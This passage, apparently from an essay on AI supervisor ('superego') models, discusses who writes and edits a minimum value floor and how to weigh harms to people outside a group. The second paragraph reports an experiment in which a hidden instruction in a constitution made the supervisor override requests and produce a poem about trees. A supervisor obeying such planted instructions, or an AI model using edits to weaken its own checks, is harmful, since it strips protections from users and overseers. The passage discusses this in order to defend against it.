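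The floor raises the same dispute at a higher level, because no group can opt out of it. Some of the superego's designers take part in the organisation whose work its floor draws on. An alternative is to ask the public. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that Wu and colleagues cite, used public input to align a language model. Ali and colleagues take up the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that the central task is to find fair processes for deciding whose values count. A fair process might still produce a floor that some groups reject, but those groups would have a way to contest it.

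Who can edit the floor matters as much as who wrote it. Watson and colleagues hid an instruction in one constitution telling the superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The superego obeyed at first, then began refusing after repeated attempts. When the researchers edited the floor to permit such overrides, it obeyed again. Anyone who can edit the floor can therefore undo the protections that depend on it, so developers should restrict and record changes to it.

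### Harm to people outside the group

A group may approve of an output that harms someone outside it. Members of an online forum might all accept a post that reveals a critic's home address, and a supervisor tuned to the forum would approve it too. Better tuning makes the problem worse, because the supervisor then matches the group's verdict more closely. A minimum rule for all groups against exposing private information would block the post whatever the members think.

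Critics can reply that people also disagree about what counts as harm. Union members may believe the employer's leaflet harms them, while managers see it as ordinary persuasion. A floor that forbids everything any outsider considers harmful leaves almost nothing for groups to decide, but one that covers only violence, fraud and similar wrongs will miss harms that are real though disputed.

For disputed cases, the people affected can take part in the verdict. The two-step design would help because its first step records whom an output affects, so the supervisor could consult their standard as well as that of the user's group. If the smallest group in the example is the people the notice is about, their acceptance of 0.1 is a reason to give them more than 10% of the weight. A jury with reserved seats can do this, unlike a mean weighted by population.
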